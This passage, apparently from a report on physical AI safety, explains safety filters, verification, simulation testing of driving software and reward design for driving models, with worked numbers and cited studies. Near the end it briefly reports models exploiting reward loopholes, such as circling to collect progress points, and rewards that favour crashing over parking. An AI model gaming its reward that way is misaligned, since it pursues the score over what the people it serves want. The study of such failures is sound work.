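For example, a robot moving straight towards a person who stands still might have to stay at least 0.5 metres away. The margin is *h* = *D* − 0.5, where *D* is the distance in metres. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, the robot's speed towards the person can be at most 2(*D* − 0.5). At 0.8 metres, this is 0.6 m/s. If the policy outputs 1 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6, and if the policy outputs 0.4, the filter changes nothing. At 0.5 metres, the limit is zero. If a disturbance pushes the robot to 0.4 metres, the limit becomes −0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away.

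Suppose the sensors overestimate the distance by 0.3 metres. When the person is 0.8 metres away, the filter receives a reading of 1.1 metres and allows 1.2 m/s, twice the proper limit. If the error persists, the robot keeps closing in until the reading approaches 0.5 metres and the real gap approaches 0.2 metres, yet the condition would hold at every step in the robot's log.

The example also leaves out the person's movement and the limits of the motors. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 0.8 metres away, the robot would have to retreat at 1 m/s, which is impossible with a wall behind it. Even if the person stands still, a robot approaching at 1 m/s must be able to slow down at 2 m/s² to stay within the limit. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, address cases in which no action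 satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the motors. For systems described by linear equations, they derive tests that engineers can run in advance to find a region where such an action always exists.

### Reachability and backup controllers

Reachability analysis computes every state that a system could reach from a given set of starting states. If none of them is dangerous, the system is safe under the assumptions made. Suppose a car is travelling at between 14 and 16 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by between 4 and 8 m/s². If it brakes now, it will stop between 12.3 and 32 metres ahead, so a pedestrian standing 35 metres away is safe. The analysis cannot prove that a pedestrian 30 metres away is safe, although most combinations of speed and braking would stop the car in time.

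The calculation can also run backwards, from the collision to all the states in which it has become unavoidable. A filter then needs to intervene only when the system is about to enter one of these states. The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, divides the possible states into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a position and a speed need 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it would need 10²⁸.

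Researchers therefore often train a neural network to approximate the answer, which gives up the proof. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a gap between what such filters can do in theory and in practice. In one of its examples, a filter kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also kept it from lifting the bag.

A simple backup controller avoids most of this computation. Before each action, the software checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to a safe state afterwards. If so, the policy's action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup and the check work, however complicated the policy is. This is a form of run-time assurance, the subject of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Zhao and colleagues suggested that such a simple backup could justify high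 confidence in a car before road tests.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives an example in which the backup could be simply to stop. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop safely. If a pallet blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the software should already have rejected the policy's command.

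Stopping is a good backup only where it is safe to stop, as the Wuhan outage showed. The check also needs reliable sensor data, because a fault that makes the policy miss an obstacle may make the check miss it too.

### Verifying the neural network itself

Filters and backups treat the policy as a black box, whereas neural network verification tools try to prove properties of the network itself. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. For example, the inputs might be all versions of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and the property that the network still labels the photograph "stop sign". The tool then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

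Many tools take a whole set of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can output. Suppose a neuron outputs 2*p* − *q*, or zero if that is negative, where *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *q* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Over many layers these ranges become too wide to prove anything, partly because simple methods ignore that several neurons depend on the same input. The tools then split the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

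Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* on seven tools that competed on up to 25 sets of problems. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The problems included image classifiers and networks for aircraft collision avoidance. One tool, CORA, can also analyse a network in a control loop, such as a network that has to keep a car at a safe distance for a set time. Another has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

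VLAs often have billions of parameters, far more than most networks in such competitions. Bigger computers and better algorithms may narrow this gap, but engineers would still have to specify exactly which images a proof covers. They can define "all images within 1% of this one", but nobody has an exact definition of "all images that contain a cyclist", which a proof about noticing cyclists would need.

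### When the perceived world is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to the world as the machine perceives it. In Or's account, the warehouse robot's outdated map shows a clear aisle where there is a pallet. The policy proposes a shortcut, the instruction is harmless, and the controller accepts the speed because the map shows enough room, so every check passes and the robot hits the pallet.

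One way to handle this error is to include it in the proof. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the system's estimate of its state is never off by more than a known amount *ε*. They then tighten the barrier condition so that it holds for every state consistent with the estimate. In the one-dimensional example, an *ε* of 0.3 metres lowers the speed limit by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. At a reading of 1.1 metres, the robot may move at 0.6 m/s instead of 1.2, which is still safe if the person is really 0.8 metres away. But when the reading is accurate, the robot now stops 0.8 metres from the person, so it can't do jobs that require it to come closer. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway.

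This restores the guarantee if *ε* is right, so engineers need a value they can trust. They can calibrate it by comparing the system's estimates with accurate measurements. In a method called conformal prediction, they might collect 999 errors and take the 990th smallest as the bound. The next error then has at least a 99% chance of being within the bound, provided it comes from the same conditions as the others.

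At 20 camera images a second, an error rate of 1% still means one breach every five seconds on average. The next image may correct the estimate, but perception errors tend to last as long as the glare or obstruction that causes them. Establishing a bound that fails for only one image in a million would take about a million measured errors, and at 20 images a second the bound would still fail about every 14 hours. It would also no longer be valid in new conditions, much as mileage from a dry city is weak evidence about driving in snow.

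Another reply, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is that developers can check the sensing system against recorded data, and that around 100,000 hours would be enough for their target of one death per billion hours. This relies on using separate sensing systems. If two systems each miss a danger in one hour out of 32,000, and their misses are independent, both miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, which is a better reason to expect independence than having separate programming teams, but heavy snow can affect both.

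### What filters do for learned policies

Recent experiments show how well safety filters protect when their assumptions hold only roughly. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a robot arm. A vision-language model names the object that the arm is most likely to hit, and other software locates it and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper. A theorem guarantees that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

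*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the filter to the wrist and forearm and makes it track moving objects. The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds, so it can run at every step, whereas each call to the VLA takes 177 milliseconds.

| Test | Trials with a collision, no filter | Trials with a collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: fixed obstacle, gripper cannot rotate | 81.3% | 22.1% |
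| Hu and colleagues: fixed obstacle, full movement | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| Agarwal: average of six conditions, most with a moving object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal: object moves 30 cm, located by camera | 46.0% | 22.4% |
| Agarwal: same movement, exact position and shape supplied | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Agarwal: real robot arm, 16 trials each | 11 trials | 3 trials |

The filters prevented more than half of the collisions in every test, but collision rates stayed far above the zero in the theorem. These rates don't predict everyday accidents, since the researchers deliberately put obstacles in the arm's way. In the simulations, a trial also counted as a collision if the object moved by more than a millimetre. Agarwal found that, in trials with a filter, the arm itself had touched the object in only about half of the counted collisions.

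Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception for the remaining collisions. Their software sometimes picked the wrong object or discarded so many outlying measurements that the ellipsoid was too small. But Agarwal's test with exact positions still had collisions in 18.4% of trials, so better perception alone would not be enough. Agarwal's system leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, only approximates how each part of the arm will move, and omits the object's speed from the safety condition. When no action satisfies that condition, the system carries out the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result and does not claim a guarantee for the complete system.

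Filters can also stop a robot from finishing its work. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of trials in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when a filter guarded the whole forearm. Overall task success barely changed, because many trials that had succeeded with a collision now succeeded without one, and others failed safely. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains one cause. If an obstacle blocks the path, the closest safe action may leave the arm stalled beside it, because the filter corrects one step at a time without planning a way round. The paper's method keeps the barrier condition and adds a preference for safe actions that lead past the obstacle.

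The filter may also push the arm into positions that are absent from the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy's next commands may make no sense. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on more varied demonstrations, so that it can continue after a correction.

### Written rules and meaning

Even with perfect sensors, a proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that the right place for this line depends on what a society accepts. A merge that is normal in one city may be rude or frightening in another. RSS at least makes the choice explicit, so a regulator who thinks *B* = 8 m/s² is too optimistic can ask for 10 and calculate how much more road space that would take. After a crash, investigators can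 compare the actual braking with the braking the company assumed.

Such a formula is much harder to write for dangers that depend on meaning. A barrier function that keeps a robot arm away from a cup works the same whether the cup holds cold water or boiling oil. The filters of Hu and colleagues and of Agarwal rely on a vision-language model to choose which object to protect, and the proof covers only what happens after that choice. In one of Agarwal's tests, the model gave a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 trials, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

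## Simulation and staged tests: finding rare dangers before the road does

A simulated car can encounter a thousand red-light runners in an afternoon without endangering anyone. Unlike a proof, simulation also doesn't require an exact definition of "cyclist", because engineers can run the complete driving software and see whether it hits one. According to *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), the company's software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. How useful those miles are depends on which parts of the world the engineers simulated and which they took as given.

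### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest test is to feed recorded camera, lidar and radar data from a real drive into a new version of the software. Because the recorded events are real, this is a good way to check whether the new version detects a cyclist the old one missed. The test assumes that the car follows the same path as it did in the original drive.

Suppose the recorded car passed a van at 10 metres a second, and the new software slows the car to 8. After three seconds the simulated car is 6 metres behind the recorded one, and it needs images from a spot where there was no camera at that moment. The other road users also move exactly as they did in the recording, so a driver who was following at a safe distance may now hit the slower car instead of braking.

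Engineers can rebuild a recorded scene in 3D and render it from new positions, but Waymo reports that the rendering breaks down if the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the sensors never recorded parts of that view. Engineers can also replace the recorded road users with software models that react, but the result then depends on how well those models imitate people.

### Rebuilding fatal crashes

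In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated how Waymo's software would have handled real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a driverless service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' paths and speeds from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Waymo then substituted its February 2021 software for one human driver at a time. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and vehicles unlike Waymo's, which left 72 crashes with 91 driver roles for the software to take.

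If the original driver was speeding, a car keeping to the speed limit would arrive later and might miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore shifted the car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle did not brake or swerve, which made the test harder than most real encounters.

| Role that Waymo's software took over | Simulated | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
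|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose surprising move began the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the four milder ones, the reduction in severity varied a lot. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%.

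The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks. The original drivers had run red lights, misjudged gaps or drifted out of their lanes, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost automatically. A collection of human crashes also omits those that only a machine would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of human mistakes, the zero-failure rule would exclude only failure rates above about 6%.

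The 39 responding roles are a better test of skill, but they depend on details that the records often lacked. The simulated sensors performed at their average level. Most of the surrounding traffic was left out, so no lorry blocked the view of a turning car. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses that could have become collisions at slightly different speeds. The researchers ran every case five times and kept the worst outcome, but all five runs used the same reconstruction. They warn against judging a system by these crashes alone, because a developer could tune the software to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.

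### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set a higher standard in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Their computer model, NIEON, represents a human driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict" at all times, which no real person manages consistently.

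The model's response time depends on when another road user first does something surprising and on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. Waymo fitted this response time to records of human crashes and near-crashes. Once it responds, the model brakes, and its deceleration rises by 30 m/s² per second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.28 seconds. It can also swerve.

The researchers set aside the three rear-end crashes, which left 36 responding roles. In 20 of them, Waymo's car avoided the crash by acting early and gently, for example by slowing down when another car edged into a junction. The other 16 needed an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's software avoided 12 of those crashes and the model avoided 10. Avoiding crashes and making the remaining impacts milder cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% for Waymo and 84% for the model. Waymo also did better in each of the six crashes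 that the model failed to avoid, mainly because it responded earlier.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. The model starts at the speed and position Waymo's car had already reached, so it benefits from Waymo's caution up to that point. In one case, though, starting at Waymo's speed made the model's crash slightly more dangerous than the real one, because Waymo's car was driving at the speed limit and the original driver had been going just under it.

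The sample is also small. Only two crashes separate Waymo from the model, and if each had been a coin toss, Waymo would have come out ahead in both a quarter of the time. Waymo built the model and tested both the model and its own system in its own simulator. It has since used the model to defend one of its cars after a crash in Santa Monica.

### Searching for failures

Crash records contain only the dangers that have already hurt someone. To find others, engineers can use an algorithm that varies what the other road users do and keeps the variations that bring the tested car closer to a crash. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies, 87 of which identify or generate dangerous cases of this kind.

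*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to steer the eight cars nearest to the tested one and rewarded for causing crashes. At each step, a tenth of a second long, each car had 33 possible actions, which makes about 1.4 trillion combinations for the eight cars. The network learned nothing at first because hardly any steps were relevant to a crash. It succeeded once the researchers removed the 99.3% of steps with no danger nearby. In one crash it produced, a car cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, surrounding the tested car.

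Real drivers hardly ever cooperate like that, and perhaps nobody could have escaped. A search can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. If it finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

To estimate a crash rate, a simulator has to reproduce ordinary traffic in realistic proportions. Virtual cars, like real ones, then drive enormous distances in which nothing happens. A statistical method called importance sampling reduces this uneventful driving by simulating dangerous events much more often than they occur in real traffic, then giving each resulting crash less weight to correct the estimate.

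Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in one of every 100 of those hard stops and never otherwise. Its true rate is then one crash per million trips, so simulating ordinary traffic would take 50 million trips to produce about 50 crashes. A tester can instead make the car ahead brake hard on every second trip, which produces 5,000 hard stops and about 50 crashes in only 10,000 trips. Because hard braking was 5,000 times as common as in reality, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes therefore count as 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, or one per million, which matches the true rate using 1/5,000 as many trips.

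In general, if *P*(*x*) is the probability of a sequence of events *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, a crash in that sequence is weighted by *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimate is correct on average as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every sequence that can end in a crash in real traffic. If the tester never simulates a child running into the road, the estimate will leave out such crashes, no matter how many trips are simulated.

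*P*(*x*) also has to be right. If real drivers brake hard on one trip in 1,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. Running more trips would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A team including Duchi and Tedrake used importance sampling in 2018 to estimate the accident probability of a complete driving system on a simulated highway. Feng and colleagues extended the method to longer and more varied drives. In their simulator, the surrounding cars behave normally until a neural network selects one of them to make a dangerous move at a critical moment. The table gives the number of test drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

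| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Accelerated testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

As a check, the researchers also ran 234 million short drives on the two-lane highway without accelerating the tests. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated tests, but after reweighting, the crash rates, types and severities agreed. Both sets of drives used the same model of human traffic, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real drivers behave like the model. The model also covered only other vehicles and the shape of the road, not weather.

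### Closed courses

The last two rows of the table come from tests of a Lincoln that drove on closed courses in Michigan among computer-generated cars. Its brakes, its tyres and the road were real, and a crash with a virtual car did no damage. But because the other cars existed only in software, the tests did not check whether the Lincoln's cameras and lidar could detect a real car in difficult conditions such as low sun.

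Engineers can test the sensors too if they use foam cars and dummies. But they have to set up each run by hand, so they can test only a small number of situations, and only ones somebody has thought of.

### A planner that crashed every 240 miles

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that the same University of Michigan research group built later. Each hazard in it has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower has a small chance of failing to brake. The researchers adjust these probabilities until the simulated traffic has as many accidents as real traffic.

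They tested the planning module of Autoware, the open-source driving software that also drove the Lincoln. In about 6,000 episodes, it had 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 240 miles. They used a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was more than 2,000 times as high. Faulty perception cannot explain this, because the simulator supplied the true position of every road user and state of every traffic light.

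The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human rate nearly matches the rate of reported crashes in the RAND study, and people don't report every bump, whereas a simulator can log them all. If people reported only one crash in ten, the gap would still be a factor of about 220.

Some of the crashes were also mainly other drivers' fault. In one, a car cut in, and Autoware braked to a complete stop and then pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues still count the slow start as a weakness, because a quicker one might have prevented the crash. A test that presented hazards one at a time could easily have missed this problem, because the danger came from two events in a row.

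The result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which run different software. Sun and colleagues also did not compare it with Autoware's record on real roads. Such a high rate would be quick to check, because 2,400 miles of driving should produce about ten crashes, but nobody should run that test in public traffic.

### Simulators that learn from video

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a machine's sensors will record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the machine does. Engineers can use one as a simulator without building every object by hand.

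Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can type a request for snow, move other road users around, or send the car down a route it did not take on the original drive. They have generated scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

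Waymo gives no figures for how well the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road, and such figures would be hard to get for the strangest scenes. Engineers can compare simulated lidar data from a normal street with real recordings, but if no Waymo has ever encountered an elephant, there is no recording to compare. Generating an elephant scene on request also doesn't show how often cars encounter one, so the model helps more with finding failures than with estimating crash rates. Sun and colleagues add that in earlier video simulators, unrealistic behaviour and violations of physics became more common the longer a simulation ran. Waymo says a more efficient version of its model stays realistic over longer scenes.

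Researchers have directly measured how well simulation matches reality for robot arms. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would record as it moved. They ran eight versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) in these generated videos, for eight seconds at a time, and human judges decided whether each attempt succeeded. The team then repeated the tests on real robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

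The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success rates the most. Extra objects on the table had the least effect, a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up had the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, although it was calculated from only a handful of points.

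A simulator's predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If it predicts success rates of 20%, 30% and 40% for three policies, and the real rates are 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1. A developer can use such a simulator to choose the best policy, but not to show that the policy drops a knife less than once in a million attempts. A simulator that underestimates success can also underestimate danger, because a robot that fails to pick up the knife in simulation never gets as far as doing something dangerous with it.

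The team also edited hazards into the scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. They reproduced some of this behaviour on real robots, so searching in simulation did reveal real faults, and it put no one at risk.

### What stays outside the simulation

Contact is hard to simulate, both in learned video models and in conventional physics simulators, where soft objects are particularly difficult. Small errors can change the outcome. To hold a 300-gram glass between two fingers, a robot must squeeze with a force of at least the glass's weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. That is 2.9 newtons if the coefficient is 0.5, but 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2. A robot that squeezes with 4 newtons would pass every test in a simulator that uses 0.5, but would drop the wet glass in a real kitchen.

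Simulations also miss hazards that nobody thought to include. In a simulator that tests one car at a time, the car could pass through thousands of dark traffic signals without a problem. To foresee the jam during the San Francisco power failure, engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the staff who answer its requests.

Drivers may also misread what a driverless car is about to do or act differently around it, as Scanlon and colleagues note. Simulated road users can react to the tested car, but their reactions are based on how people behave around human drivers. Suppose pedestrians discover that robotaxis reliably stop for them and begin to step out three times as often. If the car's chance of hitting someone who steps out stays the same, it will hit three times as many people as the simulator predicted. Developers cannot record this change in advance because it begins only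 when the cars are on the street.

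## Experiments on what driving models learn to pursue

A car that stops for every pedestrian who steps out may take half an hour to get down a busy street. It hits nobody, but its passenger misses a train. Whether it drives well depends on how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth, which cannot be determined by counting crashes.

A self-driving car is aligned to the extent that it makes the trade-offs that the people in and around it would want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the factors involved: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, cyclists, residents and manufacturers would weigh these differently, and the right weights may change from one city to the next. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a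 set of weights serves all these people.

### Why nobody has written down the full trade-off

Even progress is hard to score. If a car earns points for each part of the route it covers, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Compliance with traffic law is also hard to score, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no common unit. Comfort depends partly on what the passenger believes, since a car that brakes late but safely can frighten someone who thinks it hasn't detected the queue ahead.

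One proposal is to put a dollar value on everything. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of death costs 12.6 cents a mile. If we assume for illustration that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a car designed to weigh only deaths and time would add at most 11 seconds per mile to halve that risk. Pedestrians might want it to add more, since they share the risk but don't save any time.

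Engineers therefore usually give a model its objective indirectly. They can show it human driving, score its behaviour, ask people which of two drives they prefer, or rank a set of rules.

### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a network receives recorded camera images and other data and predicts what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the driver's actions. The network's objective is to do what that driver would have done.

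In an open-loop test, developers replay a recorded drive, and the model's predictions don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a road or in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next. A model can do very well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop tests.

One reason is drift. Human drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre from the kerb. If the model makes a small steering error, the car ends up in a position that is rare in the recordings. The model is more likely to make another error there, which moves the car to a position that is rarer still.

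Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, it makes 0.06 bad decisions a minute on average. If every decision after its first mistake is also bad for the rest of the minute, the average rises to about 18, or 300 times as many. An open-loop test would not reveal the difference, because each prediction starts from the recorded situation, whatever the model predicted before. The best-known remedy, called DAgger, lets the model drive, asks an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and adds the answers to the training data.

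The other classic failure is to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model does not brake for a pedestrian in front of it. A second model, whose input leaves out the dashboard, has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well.

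To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of models on simple control tasks and video games, letting one model in each pair also see the previous action. Both fitted the demonstrations closely, but in closed-loop tests the model that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. They also cite an earlier closed-loop experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared driving models with and without access to the car's recent path. The model with the path predicted human driving better, yet it averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the other model, though the counts varied widely. A model can predict well by repeating the previous action, because a driver who is braking now was almost always braking a tenth of a second ago.

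More recordings of the same kind don't remove such a cue, because the light and the braking always occur together. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to work with any selection of its inputs switched off. They then chose the best selection, either by letting the model act or by asking an expert about cases where different selections led to different actions.

### Rewards that accept too many crashes

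In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a reward. It gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward, so its objective is to maximize that total.

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards used in 19 research papers on driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of these ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine, including one from a racing game, gave the car that crashed the higher total reward.

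The other two reward functions score parking above a crash that is certain, but they may still score driving above parking when the risk of a crash is high. To find out how high, Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same expected reward. One of the two functions, for crossing a junction, deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side.

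| What the car does | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out at 20 seconds | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

If the car crosses safely with probability *p* and otherwise crashes, trying to cross is worth as much as waiting when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1,

which gives *p* = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so it treats roughly 110 metres of driving, or 0.07 miles, as worth one crash.

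A longer time limit also encourages riskier crossings. For junctions with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, so waiting until it runs out loses 3 points instead of 1. If a safe crossing still takes 4 seconds, crossing then scores better than waiting even if about one in three attempts ends in a crash, although a blocked view is a reason to be more patient.

The collision penalty in the 20-second version would have to be about 78 million instead of 10 to require a human-like rate of one crash per 540,000 miles. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, because an untrained policy that crashes often would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty in steps during training to its proper value.

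Even by the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would have been acceptable. These were academic projects, so the result doesn't show what robotaxi companies reward.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used rewards that encouraged particular driving habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is stumbling along the kerb. In other tasks, models have found loopholes, such as going round in circles to collect points for progress. Knox and colleagues saw no loopholes this obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because teams kept adjusting the reward until the behaviour looked right, as all eight teams that described their process had done. This method removes the loopholes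 that show up during development, but gives little assurance about how the car will behave in a new city.

### Human preferences and ranked rules

Engineers can show people pairs of drives and ask which is better, instead of choosing the numbers themselves. A second network learns to give each drive a score *R* that fits the answers. In a common version, the probability that someone prefers drive A to drive B is 1/(1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A))), so people prefer a drive that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The driving model then learns to get a high score.

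This captures judgements that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a merge was rude. But the scoring network can also learn the wrong cue. If the courteous drives in the sample also happen to be slow, it may learn to reward slowness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this kind of confusion persisted even with many comparisons. Because nobody has the true score, the learned one can't be checked directly. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend running the same tests on learned rewards, including the one for crashes.

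A planner with ranked rules uses no weights. It compares possible trajectories on the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Suppose the rules, in order, are to avoid collisions, obey lane markings and make progress. If a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line, the car waits behind it, even for an hour on an otherwise empty road, because no amount of progress can justify crossing the line.

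A strict ranking can also stop the car from driving at all, because if the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, the safest choice is to stay parked. Engineers can set a threshold below which all risks count as equal, but choosing the threshold brings back the trade-off between safety and progress. The ranking itself can be wrong, as when Waymo had to issue a recall because its software ranked hazards on freeways incorrectly. Rules do offer a firm limit that an engineer can read. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed constraints on driving models still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the network.

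### Adding reinforcement learning to imitation

Recent driving models often combine these methods. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, then outputs a trajectory for about the next six seconds. The model first learned by imitation from human drives with written explanations. NVIDIA then added reinforcement learning with up to three rewards: one for a good explanation, as graded by another AI model; one for a trajectory that matches the explanation; and one for safe movement. The table shows the results of an open-loop test on recorded drives.

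| Training | Average distance from the human's path | Grade for explanation (0–5) | Match between explanation and trajectory (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for explanation and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

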